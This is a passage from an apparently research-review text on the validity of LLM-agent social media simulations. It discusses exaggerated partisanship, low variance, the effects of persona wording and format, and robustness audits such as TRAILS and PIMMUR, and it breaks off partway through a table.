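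Simulated agents can easily match the average of real people's answers while varying too little. Five people who rate a political party at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 have the same average as five agents who rate it at 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54. The people at 10 and 90 probably matter most on a simulated platform, since they have the strongest reasons to argue or to avoid each other.

Agents can exaggerate a persona in their text as well as in their ratings. Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulation a caricature if it amplifies the traits associated with a persona instead of responding to the topic as such a person might. Their method compares an agent's text with what the model writes on the same topic without a particular persona, and with what it writes for the persona without a particular topic. A strong Democrat's post about a rained-off baseball game would be a caricature if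 it read like that agent's posts on everything else, with a paragraph on climate policy. In tests of GPT-4, simulations of political and marginalized groups were especially prone to caricature, as were simulations on uncontroversial topics. This is a problem for a simulated platform, where nearly every persona states a party and many posts should be about something other than politics.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured the exaggeration in survey answers in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark from July 2026. They gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B) a respondent's demographic details and asked for that person's answers to ten questions on US attitudes or 16 on values in 63 countries. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics who were not in the test.

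On US attitudes, the best language model and the table were both 59 percent accurate, while a standard statistical model reached 62 percent. On values around the world, the table was correct about 39 percent of the time and the language models between 17 and 28 percent. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the language models ahead.

Chen and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in answers depends on group membership. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10 percent for people and 60 to 69 percent for the models.

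Part of the exaggeration may come from asking the models for a single answer. In the example of the hidden like counts, party explains 4 percent of the variation among people but 100 percent among agents that always give their party's most common answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated group differences when Chen and colleagues asked them for the probability of each answer, but those probabilities reproduced the overall US distributions almost exactly. Sonnet 4.6, the more capable of the two Claude models, exaggerated more than Haiku 4.5.

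The order of the answer options also affected the models' responses. Reversing it changed about 10 percent of the Claude models' answers on US attitudes, compared with 1 to 3 percent when the researchers reran the same prompt.

Even averages are less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. The polling firm Verasight, which published the report, has an interest in human surveys, but the pattern is plausible because models are trained on a great deal of text about Trump's approval ratings. Pew Research Center, which has run its own tests, also reports that simulated respondents represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. In a study of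 both parties, that error could make one seem to react more strongly to a new feed.

The July benchmark gave every model only a few demographic facts. Platform personas usually contain much more, so the next question is how much the extra detail helps.

### Matching a particular person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested the interview agents described earlier on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, gave the same answer as their person 68.85 percent of the time. The people themselves, when they took the survey again two weeks later, repeated their earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time. The 85 percent given earlier is the ratio of the two:

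normalized accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Agents given only demographic information scored 0.71 on the same measure, and random guessing would score about 0.33. The interviews raised an already fairly high score by 0.14.

Dividing by people's own consistency adjusts for answers that nobody could predict, but scores can still exceed 1. Suppose someone says "agree" 80 percent of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Two of their answers match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. An agent that always says "agree" is right 80 percent of the time, for a normalized score of 1.18. An agent could therefore score 1 without capturing everything predictable about the person it simulates.

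In a late 2026 revision, Park and colleagues switched to Claude Opus 5.5 and left out 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| What the agent knows | Same answer as the person | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% | 1 |

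Using the interview closed nearly half the gap between the demographic agents and people's own consistency, and combining it with survey answers closed about two thirds. Survey answers alone worked as well as the interview alone. In the 2024 analysis, agents with survey-type data had scored clearly lower than interview agents, at 0.76 against 0.85, so the new result weakens the case for interviews as the better source of personas. Interview length also mattered little, since deleting a random 80 percent of each interview reduced accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

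*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in Science Advances in 2026) reported a less encouraging result with even more data per person. The study tested "digital twins", agents that each receive one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. The researchers ran 19 new studies with both the same people and their twins, which used GPT-4.1. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share an article on social media.

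Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the simulated twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
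| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The correlation improved, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. For example, if two people answer 2 and 4, twins that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 still leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

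The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers the model gave without any personal information than to those of the person each twin simulated. On average, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. The twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those further from the centre, whose behaviour matters greatly in a study of polarization.

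Rich personal data helped much more in Park and colleagues' study than in Peng and colleagues', probably partly because the questions differed. Park and colleagues mostly asked about attitudes, and they estimate that the interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used many new tasks on which a person's earlier answers had less direct bearing. The model may also matter. When Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests with Opus 5.5, agents with only demographic information again agreed more with a generic agent (75 percent) than with the person they simulated (61 percent). Agents given interviews and surveys agreed more with the person (73 percent) than with the generic agent (64 percent). Because the two studies differ in model, data and questions, it is not yet possible to say how much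 each contributed.

Richer personas did not help Park and colleagues predict what people did with money. Participants played five games with real payments, deciding, for instance, how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic agents' predictions were off by 0.27 on average, and those of agents with both interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for every participant gave an error of 0.28. For simulations of feeds, these results outweigh the reassuring survey results, because reposting and following are choices too.

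One reason is that agents' choices were closer than people's to the ones that would earn the most money. Peng and colleagues found that twins were also too rational on questions about online platforms, where they were more likely than people to choose content strategically to influence later recommendations. A simulated recommender could learn quite different patterns from such users than from people who click on what looks interesting.

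The size of simulated effects is another problem. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and agents and expressed each effect as a difference between groups divided by the standard deviation. Demographic agents overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and agents with interviews and surveys by a factor of 4.9. Some of this follows from too little variation, since halving the standard deviation doubles the measured effect. The agents were much better at showing which effects were larger, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments. Five is a small number, but if the result holds for feeds, a simulation would be more useful for choosing which interventions to test than for estimating how well they will work. (Some of the researchers founded or hold equity in Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they collected the data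 before it existed.)

### Choosing contacts, writing posts and following others

Chang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks but Overestimate Political Homophily*, tested whom simulated people would befriend, which a survey doesn't show. They had language models form friendships among people described by their demographics. The resulting networks resembled real ones in general structure, such as the tendency of two friends of the same person to know each other, but contained too many friendships between members of the same political party.

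This makes the segregation on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, where only 8 percent of ties crossed party lines, harder to interpret. Some of it may come from the model itself, before any feed has had an effect. But friendships and Twitter follows are different kinds of tie, so the error in one can't simply be subtracted from the other.

The survey tests suggest a reason for the excess. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 among people, 0.57 among agents given only demographics, and 0.38 among agents given interviews and surveys. If party predicts nearly everything about a person, an agent can sensibly choose friends by party to find others with similar views. Not all the evidence suggests that agents are more hostile partisans, though, since Peng's twins were more favourable than people towards someone who donates to both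 parties.

The evidence that agents write like the people they simulate is weaker. Ferraro and colleagues compared keywords from their simulation with those of the Twitter users behind the agents and found that both centred on Trump, Biden and the election. This overlap is easy to achieve when the tweets are about the 2020 election. The researchers also pooled the words within each group, partly because the users had published far more original tweets than the agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether any agent wrote like its own user.

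A more basic problem is that they misread their statistical test. They used a Mann–Whitney test to compare how often each group used its keywords, and took a p-value below 0.05 as support for similarity. The test checks whether one group's values tend to exceed the other's, so a small p-value is evidence of a difference. Both groups also used a few keywords often and most of them rarely, but this is weak evidence of similarity because almost any large collection of text has that pattern. A stronger test would be to hold back some of each user's tweets and check whether readers or a program could match an agent's posts to the right person.

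Agents may also follow other people's choices too readily. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025; published in npj Complexity in November 2026) compared five language models with people in two earlier experiments. In one experiment, 277 people judged energy policies after learning what share of others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their contacts already used. The models answered the same kinds of question and generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices before they went along.

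Hitz and colleagues then used the measured responses to simulate how a behaviour spreads through 18 friendship networks of American teenagers. The behaviour spread further as they replaced more of the people with artificial agents. The agents had answered structured questions and did not read or write posts, so the experiment isolates their response to numbers. This response is still relevant to feeds that show like counts.

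Other simulations suggest that this tendency to follow others depends on what the agents are deciding. OASIS's agents followed an initial dislike, whereas people tended to counter it, but Chuang and colleagues' agents resisted their neighbours' influence on factual questions. When the underlying model doesn't strongly favour one response, other agents' responses may largely determine what an agent chooses.

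Large groups of agents can also reach agreement just by observing one another. ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment by De Marzo and colleagues (2026) in which agents saw only a stream of simple choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents stayed coordinated in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally kept a consensus in larger groups, so using a more capable model could make a simulated population more uniform. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave in the same simple task, since they normally coordinate through relationships, institutions and shared goals.

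### When individual errors cancel and when they grow

Averaging over many agents reduces random errors but not errors the agents share. If each of 500 agents independently overestimates or underestimates its person's thermometer rating by about 20 degrees, the error of their average is about 20 / √500, or 0.9 degrees. But if the model makes every agent 5 degrees too cold towards the other party, the average is 5 degrees too cold however many agents there are. Chen and colleagues make the same point about exaggerated group differences, which consistently bias conclusions in the same direction.

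Comparing two feeds removes errors that affect both equally. For example, if all agents repost every post twice as often as people do, the most reposted posts will tend to stay at the top.

An error that depends on what the feed shows doesn't cancel when two feeds are compared. Suppose people repost 5 percent of the opponents' posts they see, agents repost only 1 percent, and a new feed raises the number of opponents' posts from one in ten to five in ten. For every ten posts shown, the new feed produces 0.2 more cross-party reposts among people but only 0.04 more among agents, so the simulation understates the increase by a factor of five. Excessive political homophily is an error of this kind and could make a bridging feed look less effective than it would be with people.

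Interaction can also magnify a very small error. Suppose each share of a post reaches ten new readers, and 9 percent of readers share it again. Each share then leads to 0.9 further shares on average, and the expected total, including the original post, is:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If agents share 9.5 percent of the time, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, twice the total at 9 percent. That half-point difference would be hard to detect in a test of individual agents. An engagement-ranked feed could enlarge the gap further by showing the more popular post to more readers. The spread is limited, though, because a platform with 200 agents soon runs out of new readers and a feed has only ten places.

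Too little variation among agents can change the outcome even when their average matches that of real people. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people who each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If those numbers run from 0 to 99, the first person starts alone, the second follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If the crowd is replaced with agents whose numbers run only from 25 to 74, the average is still 49.5, but nobody joins because every agent is waiting for at least 25 others.

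A researcher can check how much such errors matter on a particular platform. If a test shows that agents repost opponents too rarely, for example, the researcher can raise that rate to the human level in the simulation and rerun every feed. The ranking of the feeds deserves more confidence if it stays the same after the correction.

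## Experiments that change the persona text and other design choices

Researchers can test how much an agent's instructions matter by rewriting the persona and keeping the platform the same. Michailidis and colleagues did this in October 2026 on a version of Larooij and Törnberg's platform. Agents formed almost no ties across party lines when their personas included the usual partisan sentences. Deleting a few of those sentences raised cross-party ties to rates approaching those of some real Twitter networks.

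### Taking partisan sentences out of the persona

The researchers removed three kinds of statement cumulatively.

| Version | What the persona has lost | Example of the newly removed text |
|---|---|---|
| Full persona | Nothing | |
| 1 | Love and hate lists | "You hate Donald Trump" |
| 2 | Lists and party identity | "You are a strong Democrat" |
| 3 | Lists, party identity and past vote | "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020" |

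Even version 3 contains some politics. The Californian data analyst described earlier would still be "slightly liberal" and consider health care and race relations among the country's main problems. Without any political content, agents could hardly sort themselves by party, so the test would have been trivial.

Each version ran ten times, with 500 agents and 5,000 steps per run, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. Runs on GPT-5.4-mini used the smaller set-up described earlier. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini with the out-partisan boost; the other models and a chronological feed gave consistent results.

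Before interacting, every agent answered a questionnaire, with a separate request for each question. It rated both parties on the feeling thermometer, said whether members of each were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean, and said whom it would follow. The real respondents behind the personas had also answered the thermometer questions, so their ratings can be compared directly with the agents' ratings.

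Agents with full personas had a thermometer gap about 15 points wider than the respondents'. Removing the love and hate lists reduced the gap to the respondents' level, and removing more text reduced it further. The lists probably widened the gap because they describe ratings of 91 and 100 with the same words, "You love", just before the model has to give the rating again.

Deleting the lists did not change the agents' answers to the other questions. With full personas, all the Democratic agents called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the Republican agents said the same of Democrats. These judgements and the agents' stated preference for following their own side weakened only when the party sentence was removed. A researcher who checked only the thermometer ratings would have concluded that deleting the lists solved the problem.

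The platform runs followed a similar pattern. The E–I index rose substantially as partisan text was removed from the persona, and the largest significant change came after removing both the lists and the party sentence. Strong partisans also lost some of their advantage in reposts. Michailidis and colleagues found no significant change in clustering, which measures how often two of an agent's contacts are connected to each other.

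Deleting the same statements from only the public biographies had little effect. This matches the result of Larooij and Törnberg's test of hidden biographies, which also suggested that agents do most of their sorting earlier, when they choose what to repost.

### The two Twitter benchmarks

Michailidis and colleagues compared the networks with two observational studies to judge whether any version was realistic. Halberstam and Knight studied a network built from 2.2 million political tweets around the 2012 US elections. They classified users as liberal or conservative by the politicians those users followed, and found cross-party following rates of 33 percent for liberals and 20 percent for conservatives. Gopal and colleagues studied about 4,000 US state legislators and found that 21.5 percent of connections crossed party lines.

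Neither group resembles ordinary users. People who follow politicians are likely to be stronger partisans than average, and legislators have professional reasons to follow colleagues in the other party. The data also come from unusual periods, an election campaign and the first year of the pandemic. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and use the studies as outside reference points, not as validation.

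Party sizes affect these rates just as they affect the E–I index. If 60 percent of agents are Democrats and ties form at random, 40 percent of Democrats' ties but 60 percent of Republicans' ties will cross party lines. The feeds also don't match, because the simulation reserves half of each agent's feed for opponents and Twitter did not.

No version of the persona matched every benchmark.

| What the persona has lost | Closest match | Where it misses |
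|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Thermometer gap too wide; virtually no cross-party ties |
| Lists | Thermometer gap | Cross-party ties still far too rare |
| Lists and party identity | Cross-party ties of Republican agents | Too few cross-party ties among Democratic agents; thermometer gap too narrow |
| Lists, party identity and past vote | Cross-party ties of Democratic agents | Thermometer gap too narrow |

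On the questionnaire, with all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0 percent of Democratic agents and 22.4 percent of Republican agents said they would follow a member of the other party. The Republican figure is close to Halberstam and Knight's 20 percent, but the Democratic figure is well above their 33 percent. Saying one would follow someone is also different from actually following them.

The greater reluctance of Republican agents is consistent with those observational rates, but a 2021 field experiment on Twitter by Mosleh and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans favoured their own side about equally when forming ties. The observational difference could come from who was available to follow, and the simulated one could come from training text that portrays Republicans less flatteringly. We cannot tell from the match alone whether these explanations are right.

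Michailidis and colleagues advise against adopting whichever version comes closest to the 21.5 percent. The table shows that the version that best matches one measure is wrong on another, so a researcher would only be choosing which error to keep. A network that reached 21.5 percent would still not be well mixed, because that figure corresponds to an E–I index of −0.57. The paper's description of a shift "toward almost full integration" therefore seems too strong.

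### Salience and the soccer test

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a few sentences have so much influence because of salience, which is how prominent a trait is in someone's mind at a given moment. A survey-based persona presents every answer as equally important on every turn, whether the agent is reading about an election or a baseball game. Since language models tend to write text consistent with their prompts, each political statement can work as a standing instruction to act politically.

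Telling the model that a person dislikes politics may not keep it from writing about politics, because a sentence such as "You never talk about politics" still puts the topic in the prompt. Michailidis and colleagues cite research on "ironic rebound", in which an instruction not to think about something brings it up.

If partisan statements dominate because the persona contains little else of interest, adding other interests might weaken them. The researchers told half of the agents "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". Political polarization stayed the same in every version of the persona. Sorting by soccer preference increased unevenly as political statements disappeared, but it soon levelled off and never became as strong as sorting by party.

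The increase fits the salience explanation, because the soccer sentence had less competition in a shorter persona. However, one sentence about soccer is a small addition to a persona with several political statements. Agents can sort by soccer only if the posts reveal who likes it, and comments on general news will more often reveal party. The model may also have learned from its training text that Democrats and Republicans dislike each other, and learned nothing similar about soccer fans. The party label would then matter because of what the model associates with it, even if it were no more prominent than anything else in the persona.

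A more direct test could keep the persona's facts the same but show the model the party sentence only on turns when the feed contains political posts, much as agents in the 2023 town retrieved memories relevant to their current situation. If cross-party reposts of non-political posts then increased, salience would be a good explanation for the earlier avoidance. If agents avoided opponents just as often, the learned associations would be the more likely cause.

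### The same persona in another format

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to change only how information was presented while keeping the information the same. They began with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each, and two who always defect earn 10 each.

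The persona described a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour. Its three versions were a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a small table. Two GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 percent with the bulleted list. The next table shows the change in cooperation relative to the paragraph version, in percentage points, averaged over 30 runs per condition.

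| Model | Bulleted list | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The three versions differ slightly in wording. The paragraph describes someone "focused on maximizing" the payoff, while the list gives commands such as "Maximize your long-term payoff". The table uses nearly the same commands as the list, yet GPT-5.2 agents given the table still cooperated 97 percent of the time, so the commands alone can't explain the collapse. A smaller complication is that the program records a defection whenever it cannot read an answer after a retry, so a format that produced more malformed answers would look less cooperative.

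Interaction between agents changed the size of these effects. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. For GPT-5.2, switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by 27 points on average against these strategies, compared with 75 points when two agents played each other. Switching to the table changed it by 59 points against the fixed strategies but only 1 point between two agents. A researcher testing agents one at a time would have judged the table riskier, although the list had the larger effect when agents interacted.

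Ye and colleagues also ran an echo-chamber simulation, because a two-move game is very different from a social network. The simulation used 100 agents over 15 rounds, in a fixed network where each agent had about eight neighbours. Each agent's stance on AI regulation was also fixed, on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Active agents read recent posts by their neighbours and then posted, reposted, replied or stayed silent.

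The main outcome was stance assortativity, which measures whether agents interact with others of the same stance more than chance would predict:

stance assortativity = (same-stance share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The share of interactions expected within groups by chance depends on how many reposts and replies each stance group gives and receives. If the expected share is 50 percent and the observed share is 60 percent, assortativity is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. A value of 0 means no preference, 1 means agents interact only within their own group, and a negative value means they interact across groups more than chance predicts.

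Ye and colleagues compared bulleted personas with prose ones and separately changed three features of the simulation.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose persona instead of bullets | −0.194 | −0.002* | −0.035 | −0.023* |
| Chance of acting each round: 50% instead of 30% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | −0.009* | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
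| Feed of up to 10 posts instead of 5 | +0.001* | +0.010* | +0.015 | +0.008* |

An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, the persona's format mattered far more than anything else in the table, and doubling the feed had almost no effect. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the format hardly affected assortativity. Format therefore does not matter more than the feed for every model, and each model has to be tested to find out whether it is sensitive to format.

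The paired runs help show where the change came from. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action under both formats 99.7 percent of the time, but the same target only 55.1 percent of the time. The target figure is hard to interpret alone because feeds diverge as soon as one agent makes a different choice, and because turns without a target count as disagreements. Still, the average direction was clear over 30 pairs of runs, with prose increasing GPT-5.2's interactions with other stance groups by 5.15 percentage points.

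Like the game, this test changes more than layout, because the bulleted persona gives the agent's stance as a number with a key, such as "2 strongly support", while the prose persona puts it in words. The effect of the format can also depend on the outcome measured. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, switching to prose had no significant effect on assortativity but raised the raw share of interactions within stance groups by 7.2 points. For GPT-5.2, it lowered both measures.

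### When the format matters more than the policy

If agents have the same persona format under both feeds, the format alone can't explain a difference between the feeds, but that difference might depend on the format. For example, with invented numbers, a new feed might lower assortativity from 0.30 to 0.26 with bulleted personas but raise it from 0.11 to 0.13 with prose. Both results could be repeatable, and someone at a platform who read only one study would not know about the opposite result.

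Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their results don't show whether the effect of a feed depends on the persona's format. Their feed test varied only how many of its neighbours' recent posts an agent could see and did not compare ranking policies, which may have larger effects. A study of ranking could address both gaps by running every policy with at least two persona formats and checking whether the order of the policies stays the same.

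Comparing separate studies is riskier. If one team writes personas in prose and uses a chronological feed, while another writes them in bullets and uses a bridging feed, the format could affect the results much more than the bridging does. Similarly, a researcher who adjusts a simulation until its segregation matches real data might credit the feed for a match that a change in format could have produced.

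Some of the robustness results changed between two papers by the same team. In May 2026, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* reported that the larger feed raised GPT-5.2's assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277, and it found no significant effect from changing the chance of acting. In the October experiments, the larger feed raised assortativity by only 0.001, while changing the chance of acting raised it significantly. Michailidis and colleagues cite the May result when they say that feed size can strengthen echo chambers, so that statement needs updating. Both papers found that persona format had a large effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

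### Personality mix and the choice of model

The mix of agents can matter as much as the wording of any one persona. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in 991 simulations. In a typical run, 100 agents discussed gun control and immigration for 30 rounds. They could follow and unfollow one another, and they privately reported their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3. Each persona described each trait at one of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

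One experiment kept the average personality the same and changed only how much the agents differed. When agents had similar personalities, they mostly settled on one side of the argument, and opinion variance fell from 1.26 to about 0.5. This drop is not clear evidence of a less divided society, because the share of replies between agents on opposite sides also fell, from about 17 to 4 percent, and the E–I index for opposing opinions dropped from −0.36 to about −0.7. With more varied personalities, opinions were more spread out and agents had somewhat more contact with opponents.

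This pattern arises partly because agents can't reply to many opponents when few are left. Bin Tareaf checked for this and found that personality still affected contact beyond what opinion variance predicted. For example, highly agreeable societies had nearly as many opposing pairs as the baseline (4,069 compared with 4,892), but only 25 of their 598 replies (4%) went to opponents, compared with 72 of 435 (17%) in the baseline.

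The effect of one trait also depended on the others. Raising openness increased opinion variance from 0.53 to 1.38 among disagreeable agents but lowered it from 0.97 to 0.44 among agreeable ones. This reversal appeared in three of the four models that passed a check on whether the personality instructions had worked, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Most effects of single traits were less consistent across models. For opinion variance, the direction of these effects matched between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B in six of ten cases, when about five would be expected by chance.

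The platform's feed favoured posts by agents with similar opinions, which could have caused much of the segregation. Bin Tareaf removed that preference and repeated ten of the conditions. Of 36 personality effects, 33 kept their direction, and their relative sizes barely changed. The preference for similar opinions therefore did not create the differences between personality mixes, although it could still have raised or lowered segregation in all of them. All the models were small, open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger models.

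*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison and found that the underlying model mattered more than any other choice it tested. The study ran 595 simulations while varying seven features, including the number of agents (from 64 to 4,096), the shape of the follower network and the presence of a biased news account. The choice of model explained about 27 percent of the variation in how easily a classifier could distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, and about 9 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved towards or away from consensus. The news account had the best-connected position in the network but no measurable effect on any outcome.

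Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues mostly avoided written personas. They sorted real users into 25 groups and trained a version of each model on each group's posts. The trained versions changed their survey answers nearly four times as often as a Qwen2.5-7B without this training that was given short persona prompts. Replacing persona text with training can therefore also affect results, and it won't make a simulation neutral. The comparison doesn't show which agents were more realistic, because the researchers had no human data on these opinion changes.

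### What remains of the architectural explanation

Larooij and Törnberg suggested that the cycle of reposting and following might explain why their agents segregated. The persona experiments indicate that this cycle does not explain near-total segregation on its own. Michailidis and colleagues kept the cycle the same in every version they ran, yet cross-party ties became much more common when they removed partisan sentences from the personas. The weaker link between partisanship and reposts supports the same conclusion.

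These experiments never changed the architecture, so they can't rule out that it matters. Personas and architecture may work together. For example, a partisan agent might repost only its own side, and the cycle might then turn that preference into a lasting network. Ye and colleagues found that the pattern of connections mattered even when agents kept the same stances. In their earlier paper, starting with modestly more like-minded connections raised GPT-5.2's final assortativity from 0.142 to 0.247, and a further increase raised it to 0.287.

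Larooij and Törnberg's finding that a few users attract most of the attention also stands, because Michailidis and colleagues did not measure inequality in followers or reposts, and popularity can build on itself without partisan personas. Comparisons between feeds remain valid for the personas used in them, but simulations with very partisan agents may underestimate how well a bridging feed would work with people.

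Researchers could test this by repeating the six interventions with each version of the persona. If bridging still adds only about five percentage points of cross-party ties when agents are less partisan, there will be stronger grounds for the pessimism about feeds. If it adds 20 points, the original result was mostly due to the persona. Less partisan versions aren't necessarily more realistic, though, because real partisans do prefer their own side, and removing every sign of that preference would make integration too easy.

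### Persona reporting and robustness audits

Michailidis and colleagues propose eight practices for simulations that use personas:

1. Publish the persona prompt word for word, with the rules that turned the source data into sentences.
2. Report the persona separately from the information that other agents see.
3. State which attributes should act as instructions for behaviour, and whether they should all carry equal weight.
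4. Remove components separately and together, and test the differences over repeated runs.
5. Try other ways of writing the persona from the same data.
6. Compare the results with several findings about real people, and report the mismatches.
7. Use several models, and report both the direction and the size of each effect.
8. Vary the component that the conclusion is about.

The first practice takes almost no effort and would let other researchers spot rules such as the cut-offs at 10 and 90 on the thermometer. The sixth is the hardest, because suitable data on real networks are rare. The claim about architecture did not meet the eighth.

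Ye and colleagues offer a wider audit called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It separates changes to the simulated system, such as the model, memory, network or population, from changes to how the program presents the same system to the model. The second group includes layout, instruction order, synonyms and the format of past events. TRAILS comes with a form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, where researchers write down their claim, choose the changes to test, and decide in advance what result would still support the claim.

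For example, a team might claim that a bridging feed increases cross-party ties. Before running the simulations, it could require an increase of at least three percentage points with both bulleted and prose personas in each of four models. If the increase held in every case, the team could call the claim robust within those limits. If it appeared only with bulleted personas, the team would label the claim "implementation-sensitive" on the card. If it appeared only when the starting network was already fairly mixed, the label would be "scope-limited", because real networks can also differ in how mixed they are.

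Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own GPT-5.2 experiments and classified the claim of stable cooperation as implementation-sensitive. They classified the claim that echo chambers formed as inconclusive because they had not specified how much sorting would count as an echo chamber. Researchers who use the card still have to decide which changes are socially meaningful and which are only implementation details. Ye and colleagues treated feed size as an implementation detail for their echo-chamber claim, but it would clearly be socially meaningful in a study of recommendation.

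Audits multiply the number of runs an experiment needs. Larooij and Törnberg's 35 runs would become 280 if repeated with two persona formats and four models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims* addresses this by matching the audit to the claim. A simulation meant to suggest ideas needs only enough checks to show that its result isn't a quirk of one prompt, model or random draw. An explanation of why a pattern occurs needs more checks, and advice to a platform or government needs the most.

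An agent that ignored its feed would pass every test of whether rewording the prompt changes its behavior, so stability alone isn't a sufficient goal. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) therefore ask for agents that stay the same when only the wording changes but respond when the situation changes. In their pilot study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra played a hospital manager deciding whether to send emergency supplies to another hospital. Both responded strongly to rules that covered the two hospitals jointly, once the prompt explained how those rules applied to the decision. But under separate local rules, Terra had an 89.9 percent chance of sending the supplies with one wording and at most 0.9 percent with the other three.

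A similar check for a simulated feed could replace an opponent's polite post with an insulting one. Agents should then be less likely to follow the opponent, whether their personas are written as bullets or prose. Bin Tareaf's simulations included another easy control, a question about pizza toppings. In Qwen2.5-14B, runs with more varied answers about pizza also tended to have more extreme answers about politics, so some of the apparent political extremity probably came from how the agents used the rating scale.

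## Reviews and reproductions of published simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), the largest audit of LLM social simulations so far, assesses studies against six basic conditions for drawing conclusions about people. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. Of these studies, 91.1 percent failed at least one condition, and only 14 (2.4 percent) met all six. The other 6.5 percent failed none of the conditions that the researchers could check, but reported too little for a full verdict.

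### The six criteria

The audit is named after the initials of its criteria. It covers simulated games, markets and evacuations as well as social media. The last column of the table gives the results for the audit's 35 studies of polarization, echo chambers and information cocoons.

| Criterion | What it requires | A design that fails | All studies that pass | Polarization studies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
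| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, personalities or roles | Every agent is the same "helpful assistant" | 85.4% | 84.8% |
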